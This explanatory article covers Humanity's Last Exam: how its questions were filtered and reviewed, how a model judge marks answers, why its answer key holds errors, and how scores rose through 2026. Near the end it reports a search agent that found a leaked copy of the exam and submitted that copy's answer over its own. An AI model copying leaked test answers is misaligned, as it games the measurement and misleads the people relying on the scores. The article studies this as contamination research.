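# Rising scores and answer-key errors on Humanity's Last Exam

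## What Humanity's Last Exam is and how it is marked

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test for AI language models, with 2,500 difficult questions that have short, fixed answers, on subjects ranging from algebraic topology to hummingbird anatomy. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released it in January 2025. The best models at the time answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. By late 2026 the best were answering more than half correctly. People cite that rise as evidence of how fast AI is improving, but they also argue about it, because outside scientists who checked the exam's answers reported that many were wrong.

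### Why the organisers wanted a harder test

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Every model faces the same questions, so researchers can compare models, or this year's models with last year's, by the share they get right. This comparison becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, a problem researchers call saturation. If five models all score between 90% and 93%, the gaps between them are mostly noise, and the scores don't show how much more any of them could do.

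MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad multiple-choice test from 2021, was once hard, but by 2024 leading models were scoring above 90% on it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced HLE, gives this as the reason for building a harder test, which was meant to keep MMLU's breadth and raise the difficulty to specialist level.

In Scale AI's launch announcement for HLE, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recalled releasing a set of competition mathematics problems in 2021, when the best model scored below 10%. Three years later, scores had passed 90%, which few people had predicted. He would not guess how long HLE would stay difficult for models.

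The organisers used only closed-ended questions, which have one answer that a marker can check. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would therefore demonstrate expert-level performance on questions of this kind, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

### What is in the exam

The organisers gathered questions from the public in autumn 2024, offering a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models of 2024 failed it (the difficulty filter) and human reviewers then approved it.

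Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, and other subjects the remaining 9%. A model that gets much better at mathematics alone will therefore still raise its overall score considerably. Chemistry and biology, which outside reviewers later audited, have about 450 questions between them, so even a high error rate there affects a limited part of the exam.

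About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options each. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number, a formula or a short phrase. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions could earn up to about 5% on the whole exam. This is one reason to ignore small changes in low scores, which Phan and colleagues warn against interpreting as progress.

Around 14% of the questions come with an image that the model must understand, such as a diagram or a drawn molecule. Some models cannot take images, so testers often use just the text-only subset of 2,158 questions.

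One published sample question, filed under ecology, concerns a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tissue where one of the tail muscles attaches. It asks how many paired tendons this bone supports, and the answer is a single number.

The other, from chemistry, shows a three-step reaction in which heat turns a chain-like molecule into a compound with several rings. The model must name the type of ring closure in each of the first two steps and the type of ring-forming addition in the last, using a prescribed shorthand that records how many electrons or atoms take part and which way the ends of the molecule turn. This format condenses a long piece of reasoning into an answer that a marker can check quickly. There is no partial credit, so a model that gets only the third step wrong scores the same as one that gets all three wrong.

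The official answer to the chemistry question is also easier to check than the answer to the bone question. A competent organic chemist can rework the reaction at a desk, but a reviewer checking the bone answer needs the right anatomy paper, or possibly a hummingbird specimen.

### How the exam changed size and title

Older accounts of HLE give different numbers of questions. Scale AI announced 3,000 at the launch. The organisers soon cut the public set to 2,700, then fixed it at 2,500 on 3 April 2025, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. In that last round they removed questions that the public had correctly reported as faulty and questions that a model could answer with an easy web search, then replaced some of them from a reserve. Models scored about the same before and after. The organisers have since released corrected versions under other names, but "HLE"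 without a suffix means the 2,500-question set.

The 2,500 questions and their answers are public, so anyone can run the exam. The questions could also end up in the training data for later models, whether or not anybody intends it. To detect this, the organisers hold back a private set of similar questions. If a model scored far higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it had seen the public ones in training. Outsiders cannot yet make this comparison, because the Scale Labs leaderboard reports only scores on the public questions.

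*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper online on 28 January 2026 under a new title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), crediting the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. The old title now appears only as the expansion of "HLE". In their original abstract, Phan and colleagues said the exam was designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The *Nature* abstract drops "final" and describes the same exam as an expert-level benchmark.

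### How one answer gets its mark

Under the organisers' standard instructions, a model answering the hummingbird question must give an explanation, a final answer, and its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the answer is right.

A second language model, called the model judge, decides whether the answer in each reply matches the answer key, the reference answers that the question authors supplied. No human reads the reply. The organisers use o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, as the judge. It receives the question, the whole reply and the reference answer, but not the worked solution that every author had to submit with the question.

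The judge first extracts the final answer from the reply, or records that there is none. It then briefly explains whether the answer differs meaningfully from the key and gives a yes or no verdict on whether it is correct. A small numerical discrepancy is acceptable, but any real inconsistency or ambiguity means no. Finally, the judge records the confidence stated in the reply.

Why use a language model for this, when a program could compare two strings of characters? Because correct answers come in many forms. Phan and colleagues print a case in which the key reads

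cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n)))

and the model under test had answered

cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)).

The two expressions look very different, but the judge used a half-angle identity to convert one into the other and rightly marked the answer correct. When n = 3, for instance, both equal 1/6.

The judge may do some algebra to compare two answers, but the organisers tell it "do not attempt to solve the problem". They also tell it not to comment on the background or argue for any answer other than the key's.

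When Phan and colleagues tested o3-mini on the text-only subset, it got only 13.4% of the questions right at its high reasoning setting. If it had marked answers by its own judgment, it would have failed many correct ones, and scores would have reflected how often a model agreed with o3-mini.

This marking method does not check whether the answer key is correct. If the key gives the wrong number of tendons, a model that gives the right number is marked wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake as the question's author is marked right. Their explanations make no difference because only the final answer earns marks. A schoolteacher with a faulty answer sheet might notice that the ten best pupils all gave the same "wrong" answer, but the judge can't notice such a pattern because it marks one reply at a time. Any correction to the key has to come from people who recheck the questions.

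### Accuracy, and why two scores may not be comparable

A model's accuracy is the percentage of questions it answered correctly, according to the judge. Each of the full exam's 2,500 questions is worth 0.04 percentage points. Scale Labs reports a margin of error with every score, about two points either way for a model near 50%. The margin reflects the chance error from testing on a limited number of questions. It is calculated as if the answer key were correct, so errors in the key can raise or lower a score without widening the margin.

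Testers can also report different scores for the same model because they use different judges or different questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, uses the organisers' judging instructions with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Scale Labs expects changing the judge to make small differences in borderline cases, such as how many decimal places are enough, and asks testers to say which judge they used. Artificial Analysis also reports results on the text-only subset, so that models with and without image input answer the same questions, while Scale Labs uses all 2,500 questions.

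The most important difference between test conditions is whether the model worked alone or with tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. A model with tools can look for the anatomy paper, or compute a result that it would otherwise have to derive unaided. It might also come across the exam's published answers, unless the tester has blocked them. The organisers tried to exclude questions that a simple search would settle, but a capable model with search can read twenty papers in a row. Artificial Analysis tests without tools. Scores with and without tools measure different things, so a chart that puts both on one line will exaggerate or hide progress, depending on which came first.

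### Calibration error

Each model must also give a confidence figure, which is used to calculate a separate measure, calibration error. This is the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often the judge marks it correct. A well-calibrated model gets about half of the questions right among those to which it assigns 50% confidence.

To calculate it, testers sort the answers by stated confidence and cut them into groups. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share marked correct. They square these differences, average them with larger groups counting for more, and take the square root:

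calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)² )

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. For example, a model might answer 100 questions. On 50 of them its stated confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, a gap of 30 points. On the other 50 its stated confidence is 50% and its accuracy is 40%, a gap of 10 points. The squared gaps, 900 and 100, average 500, and the square root of 500 is about 22, so the calibration error is about 22%. Squaring gives the larger gap more weight.

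Every early-2025 model that Phan and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 70%, typically because it reported near-certainty and was nearly always wrong. The organisers attribute this to the models' failure to recognise when a question was beyond them. That is probably most of the explanation, but some of the error comes from how the exam was built. The organisers kept the questions that leading models had failed. Even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong, and a set of questions selected for such failures will make it look extremely overconfident. The effect is strongest for the few models that the organisers used as the filter.

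A smaller quirk pushes the same way: when a model states no confidence, the judge records 100%.

Calibration error depends on the answer key, as accuracy does. If a model gives the correct answer with 95% confidence but the key is wrong, its answer counts as a confident mistake.

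## How the questions were chosen, and how wrong answers got in

Question writers submitted each HLE question through a website, which ran the difficulty filter before anyone else read the question. Human reviewers then assessed it, and they and the organisers made the final choice together. A wrong answer in the original submission could survive all of these steps, and the filter made that more likely.

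### What authors stood to gain

The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. There were nearly 1,000 contributors and at most 550 prizes, so many people must have received co-authorship but no money.

The organisers needed an offer like this because no panel they could have hired would have covered both algebraic topology and hummingbird tails. But a question earned nothing unless leading models failed it, so the offer also led authors to look for questions that models got wrong.

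*Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) is an account by an economist who got a question accepted. The models were harder to stump than the economist expected, because the site used stronger ones than the free versions most people knew. Often several models missed a question but one got it right, which was enough to block it. The economist's son suggested hyperfactorials, which multiply together every whole number up to a given one, each raised to its own power (for 3, 1¹ × 2² × 3³ = 108). They found fairly small numbers at which every model failed, but the human reviewers judged the question too simple.

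### The difficulty filter

A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since models sometimes guess correctly. According to Phan and colleagues, questions with an image went to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text-only questions also went to two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

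Allowing one right answer can keep many more of the hardest multiple-choice questions. If six models each guess at random among five options, the chance that all six miss is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so a rule requiring all six to miss would have thrown out about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions that were entirely beyond the models. The chance that at most one is right is about 66%.

Authors made more than 70,000 logged attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through, a pass rate of 18.6%.

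Some questions got through by luck, because a model's answer can change from one run to the next. If each of six models gets a question right half the time, and their errors are independent, all six will miss it about once in 64 attempts. Phan and colleagues say this randomness and lucky guesses are why models scored a little above zero on an exam built from questions that models had failed.

### Two rounds of review in a few minutes per question

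The 13,000 questions then went to reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale AI recruited through Outlier, its platform for freelance specialists. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers scored it against a written scale and sent comments to help its author improve it. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved or rejected each question that had scored well. Fewer than one in four of the 13,000 made it into the public set that the organisers launched in January 2025.

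The instructions asked for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer" and suggested that reviewers spend three to five minutes on each. Reviewers did not have to check the author's solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

Full checking would have taken far more time than this limit allowed. At five minutes each, one pass through 13,000 questions takes about 1,100 hours. At an hour each, which is optimistic for research-level mathematics, it takes 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Fully checking only the questions the organisers meant to keep would have taken perhaps 3,000 hours, but they would also have needed a suitable specialist for every question.

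In five minutes, a reviewer could notice that a question was vague or that the author's solution skipped a step, but could not rework a long proof or find the paper behind an anatomical claim. The scoring scale didn't help much in catching wrong answers either, because it mostly concerned how difficult and specialised a question was, and a wrong key does not make a question look easier. Reviewers also knew that leading models had failed every question they reviewed, and some may have taken that as a sign of quality.

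### Why the filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose an author writes a moderately hard integral and drops a minus sign while working out the answer, so the key lists 7/12 instead of the correct −7/12. All six models compute −7/12, the site records six failures, and the question goes forward to review. Without this error, the models would have matched the key and the filter would have blocked the question as too easy.

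Six strong models agreeing on a different answer is the best available warning that a question's author has made a mistake, but the submission site treated that result as a success.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect could be:

e = b × c / f

Here b is the share of submitted questions with wrong keys, c is the chance that such a question passes the filter, and f is the share of all submissions that pass. The result, e, is the share of passing questions with wrong keys.

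If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%. The other 9,500 would have come from the 66,500 submissions with correct keys, only 14% of which passed. If 2% of submissions had wrong keys, the share after the filter would be 1,400 out of 13,000, or about 11%.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody measured how many submitted keys were wrong, and some wrong keys must have been rejected. If the question writer's mistake is a common one, a model may make it too, and a single match is enough to block an exact-answer question. The filter therefore removes common misconceptions and lets through more unusual errors. If only half of the wrong keys passed, the 27% would fall to about 13%.

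The 70,000 figure also counts attempts, not distinct questions, so an author who reworded one question four times made four attempts. If the attempts came from only 35,000 distinct questions, the pass rate per question was 37%, and a 5% share of wrong keys would again become about 13%. But rewording can also introduce errors. A clear question that the models keep answering correctly may get through once rewording makes it ambiguous, and an ambiguous question counts as having a wrong key.

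The organisers later estimated that experts disputed about 15% of the public set's answers. If every wrong key passed the filter, and reviewers rejected wrong keys and sound questions at the same rate, wrong keys in fewer than 3% of submissions would have been enough to produce that figure. So a high share of errors in the finished exam does not mean that its authors were careless.

### The same effect in other tests

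The best direct measurements come from image recognition, where people have rechecked the labels of some tests from scratch. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 category labels. Two separate teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could apply a filter and count how many of the images that passed had wrong labels.

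Guo did much the same with VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. An official answer counts as disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it, which is a looser standard than requiring a verified error.

| What had to fail | Share that passed | Wrong or disputed before | Wrong or disputed after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image classifier (ImageNet) | 25% | 11% | 28% | 2.5 times |
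| Six models (VQA v2) | 13% | 19% | 66% | 3.4 times |
| Four models (ImageNet) | 11% | 11% | 41% | 3.7 times |
| All 66 classifiers (ImageNet) | 4% | 11% | 61% | 5.5 times |

HLE's pass rate of 18.6% falls between the first two rows. If the filter multiplied the share of wrong keys by 2.5 to 3.7, a 5% share among submissions would become 13% to 19%, and a 2% share would become 5% to 7%. These figures are lower than the ones from Bayes' rule above because many wrongly labelled images did not pass. By Guo's formula, about 60% of them got past the single classifier and about 20% got past all 66.

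HLE's wrong keys probably passed more often than that. The ImageNet classifiers had trained on labels of the same kind and could have learned the labellers' habits, whereas if one person drops a minus sign in an integral, it is unlikely that any of six models would make the same mistake. Guo counts HLE among the tests built from model failures, but has so far published measurements only for images and questions about images. Guo also warns that the numbers need recalibrating for each new source of material.

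Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard image a difficulty filter is meant to find.

In two of Guo's cases, the material selected for difficulty had no more wrong or disputed answers than the set it was compared with. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that a standard classifier got wrong. An annotator who saw no model outputs checked a sample, and 10% of the labels they could decide on were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. AdVQA consists of questions written to fool models, and it had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%). In both cases people checked the material after the filter. Annotators chose clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A, and AdVQA's builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Guo offers this checking as an explanation for AdVQA, though only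 after seeing the result. The two cases suggest that a test can filter for difficulty without collecting many errors if the check afterwards is good enough. That check is much slower for HLE, where verifying an answer can take hours, than for a photo, where confirming that it clearly shows a goldfinch takes seconds.

Even a much more careful review than HLE's can miss many flaws. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems graded by automatic tests instead of an answer key. Three expert programmers checked every problem before its release in 2024, and nobody filtered the problems against models. In 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. To pass one problem,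 code had to define a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentions. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole set, not counting any flawed problems among those o3 solved consistently.

Medical exam questions show a similar pattern. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 questions and found 107 that every model missed. A newer model judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them, which is weaker evidence than a human audit. But on 94 of the 107, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the official one. Anyone who runs a difficulty filter already has the models' answers, so they could look for this kind of agreement with almost no extra work. It would not settle which answer is right, but reviewers could use it to decide which questions deserve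 more than five minutes.

Answer-key errors seem to become a bigger problem as models improve, because a larger share of the mismatches between a model's answers and the key come from errors in the key. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts labelled positive or negative. A strong model rated 45 of the labels extremely improbable, and 75% of those were wrong. Such errors caused a method for choosing test examples to fail when it used the strong model, while the same method worked with a model a tenth of the size.

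Not every wrong answer key comes from a question writer's mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists other recurring sources, including errors inherited from older tests and questions with no stable single best answer, for instance because the answer depends on a convention. HLE required original questions, which should have prevented most inherited errors but did not protect against answers that depend on a convention. If two branches of chemistry count something differently, a question writer from one branch may not know it, and a reviewer from the same branch won't notice.

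### What the later cleaning could catch

The organisers knew about the gap that the five-minute rule left, and after the launch they opened a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report errors until 21 March 2025. Under the terms Scale AI published, only major errors counted, and the organisers alone decided which reports qualified. If several people reported the same error, only the first to report it was paid. Anyone who posted an error publicly was disqualified. The organisers checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where they thought it appropriate.

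A bounty works well for errors that a knowledgeable stranger can spot and prove. An organic chemist, for example, might rework a reaction for the reward or the satisfaction. It works badly for obscure subjects, where perhaps a few dozen people could tell that the key is wrong and none of them is looking at the exam. Nobody had to go through the exam systematically, so a question without a report could be sound or could simply not have been checked by anyone competent. The ban on public posting also kept outsiders from comparing findings while the programme ran.

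The organisers also recruited students from leading American universities to solve sampled questions in full, the only cleaning step that required someone to work out an answer from the beginning. When a student's answer differed from the key, the organisers, the question's author and the student discussed it until they agreed. The first round covered 200 questions and revealed recurring types of imprecise question, such as open-ended ones and ones where the answer depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the exam, then audited a new sample of 200.

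A student who solves a question in full can find a dropped minus sign that a five-minute reading would miss. But two samples of 200 cover about one question in seven, and the audits improved the rest of the exam only where its errors resembled those the students had found. Strong students can also solve a mathematics problem more reliably than they can settle a disputed point of bird anatomy, so the audits were probably better at finding errors of reasoning than errors of specialist fact.

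In the last step, the organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. They picked out questions that models with search got right and models without search got wrong, using search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and the Sonar models from the AI search company Perplexity. They then checked these questions by hand. This made HLE a better test of what models know and can work out. It did little for the accuracy of the key, since a model with search reaching the same answer as the key is usually evidence that the key is right.

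Removing searchable questions can slightly raise the share of wrong answer keys if the removed questions have correct keys. For example, if 400 of 2,700 questions have wrong keys, the share is 14.8%, and removing 150 searchable questions with correct keys raises it to 15.7%. A searchable question can still have a wrong key if its author copied an error from a web page, since a model with search could find the same page and repeat the error. The reserve questions that replaced some of the removed ones had presumably passed the same filter and included some wrong keys too.

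## How scores rose from 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 Phan and colleagues ran the finished exam on eight models. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, and o1, an early reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers), answered 8.0%. Both had been used in the difficulty filter, which partly explains their low scores. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had not been used in the filter, got 8.5% and 13.4% on the text-only subset. A chart that starts from GPT-4o's 2.7% therefore overstates the progress made in the first months.

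### The leading scores and their test conditions

Most later figures come from developers, who usually publish an HLE score when they release a model. The organisers' leaderboard tests models working alone, so it leaves out the highest scores. Zoom, the video-call company, set up a second leaderboard for that reason. Zoom notes in *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong figure when asked for the record score.

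In the table below, the 2025 scores of xAI and Google are as quoted in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Stanford's AIMS Lab compiled the late-2025 result from question-by-question data. The April 2026 scores are from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). DeepSeek's scores are from *HLE With Tools*, an LLM Reference page that collects developers' scores and test settings. Artificial Analysis measured the June figure, which is reported in the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The last row is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

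| Date | Model | Alone | With tools | Questions | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | – | Full exam | Organisers |
| Jan 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – | Full exam | Organisers |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | – | Text-only | Organisers |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 20.3% | – | Full exam | Organisers |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | Full exam | xAI |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4% | Full exam | xAI |
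| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 50.7% | Text-only | xAI |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8% | – | Full exam | Google |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – | Full exam | Organisers |
| Late 2025 | Sup AI's combination of models | – | 52.2% | Part of the exam | Sup AI |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Full exam | Anthropic |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | – | Text-only | Artificial Analysis |
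| Aug 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | – | DeepSeek |
| Nov 2026 | Leader of the organisers' board | 54.8% | – | Full exam | Organisers |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | Full exam | Anthropic |

The organisers' own tests give the fairest comparison over time, because they use one judge and no tools. Their best full-exam score was 8.0% in January 2025, 25.3% that August, and 54.8% in November 2026, according to Scale Labs for the last figure. The best score rose by about 2.5 points a month up to August 2025 and about 2 points a month after that. GPT-5 led the leaderboard in August 2025 and was fifteenth by November 2026. Behind the current leader, five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored between 44.3% and 46.5%. Their margins of error are about two points each way, so their order means little.

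Calibration error has fallen too, from above 70% for every model in early 2025 to 39% for the current leader. Higher accuracy alone can produce most of that fall, even if a model is no better at judging when it is likely to be wrong. A model that always claims 90% confidence has a calibration error of 82% when it gets 8% of the questions right and 35% when it gets 55% right. The second-place model, with 46.5% accuracy, has a calibration error of only 20%, compared with the 43.5% it would have if it always claimed 90% confidence.

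### Did models pass 50% by the end of 2025?

Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. They did not say whether they meant models working alone or with tools, and that determines whether they were right.

Within six months, a system using tools scored above 50% on the exam's text-only subset. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model on each question in parallel. That score is above 50% by less than the margin of error, and Grok 4 Heavy got 44.4% on the full exam.

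Those two scores also suggest that Grok 4 Heavy did badly on image questions. A score of 50.7% on the text-only questions is about 1,094 correct answers, and 44.4% on the full exam is 1,110. If both figures come from the same run, the model got about 16 of the 342 image questions right.

Sup AI, a company that combines the answers of several models, scored 52.2% in the AIMS Lab's data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data cover 1,792 questions but include results for only 39% of the possible pairs of model and question. Two models scored exactly zero, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a capable model that would have got at least one question right by luck on any fair sample. Missing data probably explain the zeros and could have affected the other scores too.

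The forecast was a few months early for a model working alone on the full exam. No developer reported 50% under those conditions in 2025, and the best published score that August was Google's 34.8%. Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The forecast was still good, given that the best models scored below 10% when the organisers made it.

### Why one model has several scores

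xAI's mid-2025 models scored 25%, 39%, 44% or 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, depending on whether the model had tools, whether it ran as one copy or several, and whether the test included images.

Leaving out the questions with images affects some models' scores much more than others'. In early 2025, GPT-4o got 2.3% on the text-only subset and 2.7% on the full exam, and o1 got 7.8% and 8.0%. Grok 4 Heavy scored more than six points higher on the text-only subset than on the full exam.

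Scores also vary when different organisations test the same model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 29.7% in the AIMS Lab's data and 13.6% in LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam*. LayerLens, which sells model evaluations, ranked it 22nd of 97 models, in its "weak band". Web search probably explains much of the gap. In one answer that the AIMS Lab prints, Opus 4.5 cites a table in an "authoritative source" that it had evidently looked up. The two organisations may also have let the model reason for different lengths of time, and the AIMS Lab's figure covers only some of the questions.

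Entries on the organisers' leaderboard don't all cover the same questions either. One entry, at 24.37%, has a margin of error of 1.81 points, which corresponds to about 2,160 questions. It probably belongs to a model that could not take images and answered only the text-only subset.

Safeguards can lower a score as well. Anthropic sells some models in two versions, Mythos for approved users and Fable for everyone. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Some HLE questions on biology and chemistry look enough like dangerous requests to trigger these safeguards. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions and still scored 53%. If the tester counted those refusals as failures, Fable 5 got about 58% of the questions it answered.

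Another way to handle refusals is to let a different model answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a fallback that passes flagged questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Across the company's whole set of tests, about 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions from HLE and two similar tests. The resulting scores reflect answers from both models. Fable 5.2 has similar safeguards, so comparing its 74.2% with another company's figure requires knowing which model answered the flagged questions.

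Test conditions also vary among scores reported "with tools". Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, a page reader and code execution, and let it use up to 3 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per question. LLM Reference lists another test with a cap of 1 million. DeepSeek's model card does not describe its tools in detail. The judge also differs between tests, and Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 to mark Mythos Preview's answers.

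Independent checks of the newest scores are getting harder to find. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model an overall rating, but the company now calculates that rating using a corrected version of HLE instead of the original 2,500 questions.

### What longer reasoning, tools and newer models each added

Early on, longer reasoning helped most on questions whose answers a model could work out. On the text-only subset, o3-mini got 18.6% in mathematics and 15.3% in physics, but 5.2% in the humanities. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, got between 1.5% and 2.6% in all three. Reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as the number of tendons on a hummingbird's tail bone. But o3-mini and GPT-4o also had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

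Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% on the organisers' leaderboard in mid-2025. Google reported 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a closely related model that explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. The 13-point gain came from more computation, though different organisations ran the two tests. xAI gained less from running parallel copies of its model. Grok 4 Heavy, which works this way, beat Grok 4 by about six points when both had tools.

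The effects of longer reasoning and newer models on 2026 scores are hard to separate because developers usually test a new model at or near its longest reasoning setting. The newest models reason at length. Across all of Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes per task, against a median of 13 minutes for similar models, and wrote almost four times as much.

Three developers have tested the same model with and without tools on HLE, which makes the effect of tools easier to measure:

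| Model | Alone | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of questions missed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

The last column is the fairer measure because a model that already answers 57% of questions correctly has fewer left to gain. By that measure, tools helped Mythos Preview as much as they helped Grok 4, although Mythos Preview gained far fewer points. DeepSeek's model benefited most, perhaps because it had less knowledge to begin with or because DeepSeek blocked fewer pages containing the exam's answers.

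None of these three comparisons separates search from code. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of search alone on 149 medical questions from HLE, using Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba that searches the web in many steps. The underlying model got 19 questions right before Alibaba trained it for research. After that training, it got 23 right without search and 37 with it. So for this fairly small model on these medical questions, search added more than three times as many correct answers as the extra training.

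Search does not always help this much. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with six models on HLE and three other tests, in which search often added little to what a model could already answer. The researchers then kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than they had with no tools, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0% on a test of web browsing. A developer who blocks too many pages during an HLE run could therefore get a score that understates the model's ability.

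Tools account for less than half of the rise in scores. The best score without tools rose from 8% to about 55% in under two years, and tools have added another 8 to 17 points.

### How a model with search can find the exam's own answers

HLE's questions and answers are on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. The organisers require people to request access before downloading the file, but some people have uploaded copies without that restriction. Questions also appear in papers, blogs and forums. An agent that searches for the wording of a difficult question may find the question and its answer.

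Questions can leak even when someone has tried to prevent it. The AIMS Lab withholds the text of HLE questions on its public page, but it prints the official answer to several of them next to replies from models, which tend to restate a question before answering it. For example, a reader can reconstruct the whole of one question, about the incense patterns that Japanese tradition associates with chapters of *The Tale of Genji*, from the models' replies.

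NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when a model looks up a test's answers while taking the test, and distinguishes this from leakage into training data. Researchers who study search agents call it search-time contamination. It can happen even when the test came out after the model, so the model cannot have trained on it.

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often search agents find copies of HLE questions online. They ran three of Perplexity's agents on the whole exam, logged every page the agents retrieved, and flagged a question whenever one of those pages was a Hugging Face copy of it. Each agent found copies of 80 to 86 questions, about 3.4% of the exam. Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough agent, scored more than 20 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. The simpler Sonar Pro scored more than 10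 points higher.

To check whether the flagged questions were simply easier, the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Across 84 questions, that is 12 or 13 fewer correct answers, or half a point on the full exam. That difference matters little when judging a model that scores 60%, but it can reorder two models with nearly equal scores.

Leakage probably had a larger effect in that experiment than blocking Hugging Face showed, because Hugging Face is only one source. Han and colleagues also restricted the agents to pages from before HLE's release, and scores fell further than they had with Hugging Face blocked, especially for Sonar Deep Research. Some of the newer pages must have been copies or discussions of the exam, but others may have been legitimate research published in 2025, so the drop under the date limit is only a rough upper bound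 on the effect of leakage. Even with the date limit, the agents scored much higher than with no search, so most of the gain from search did not come from leakage.

In one logged case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, then found a copy of the exam with a different answer and submitted that one instead. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does this is marked correct for copying the error.

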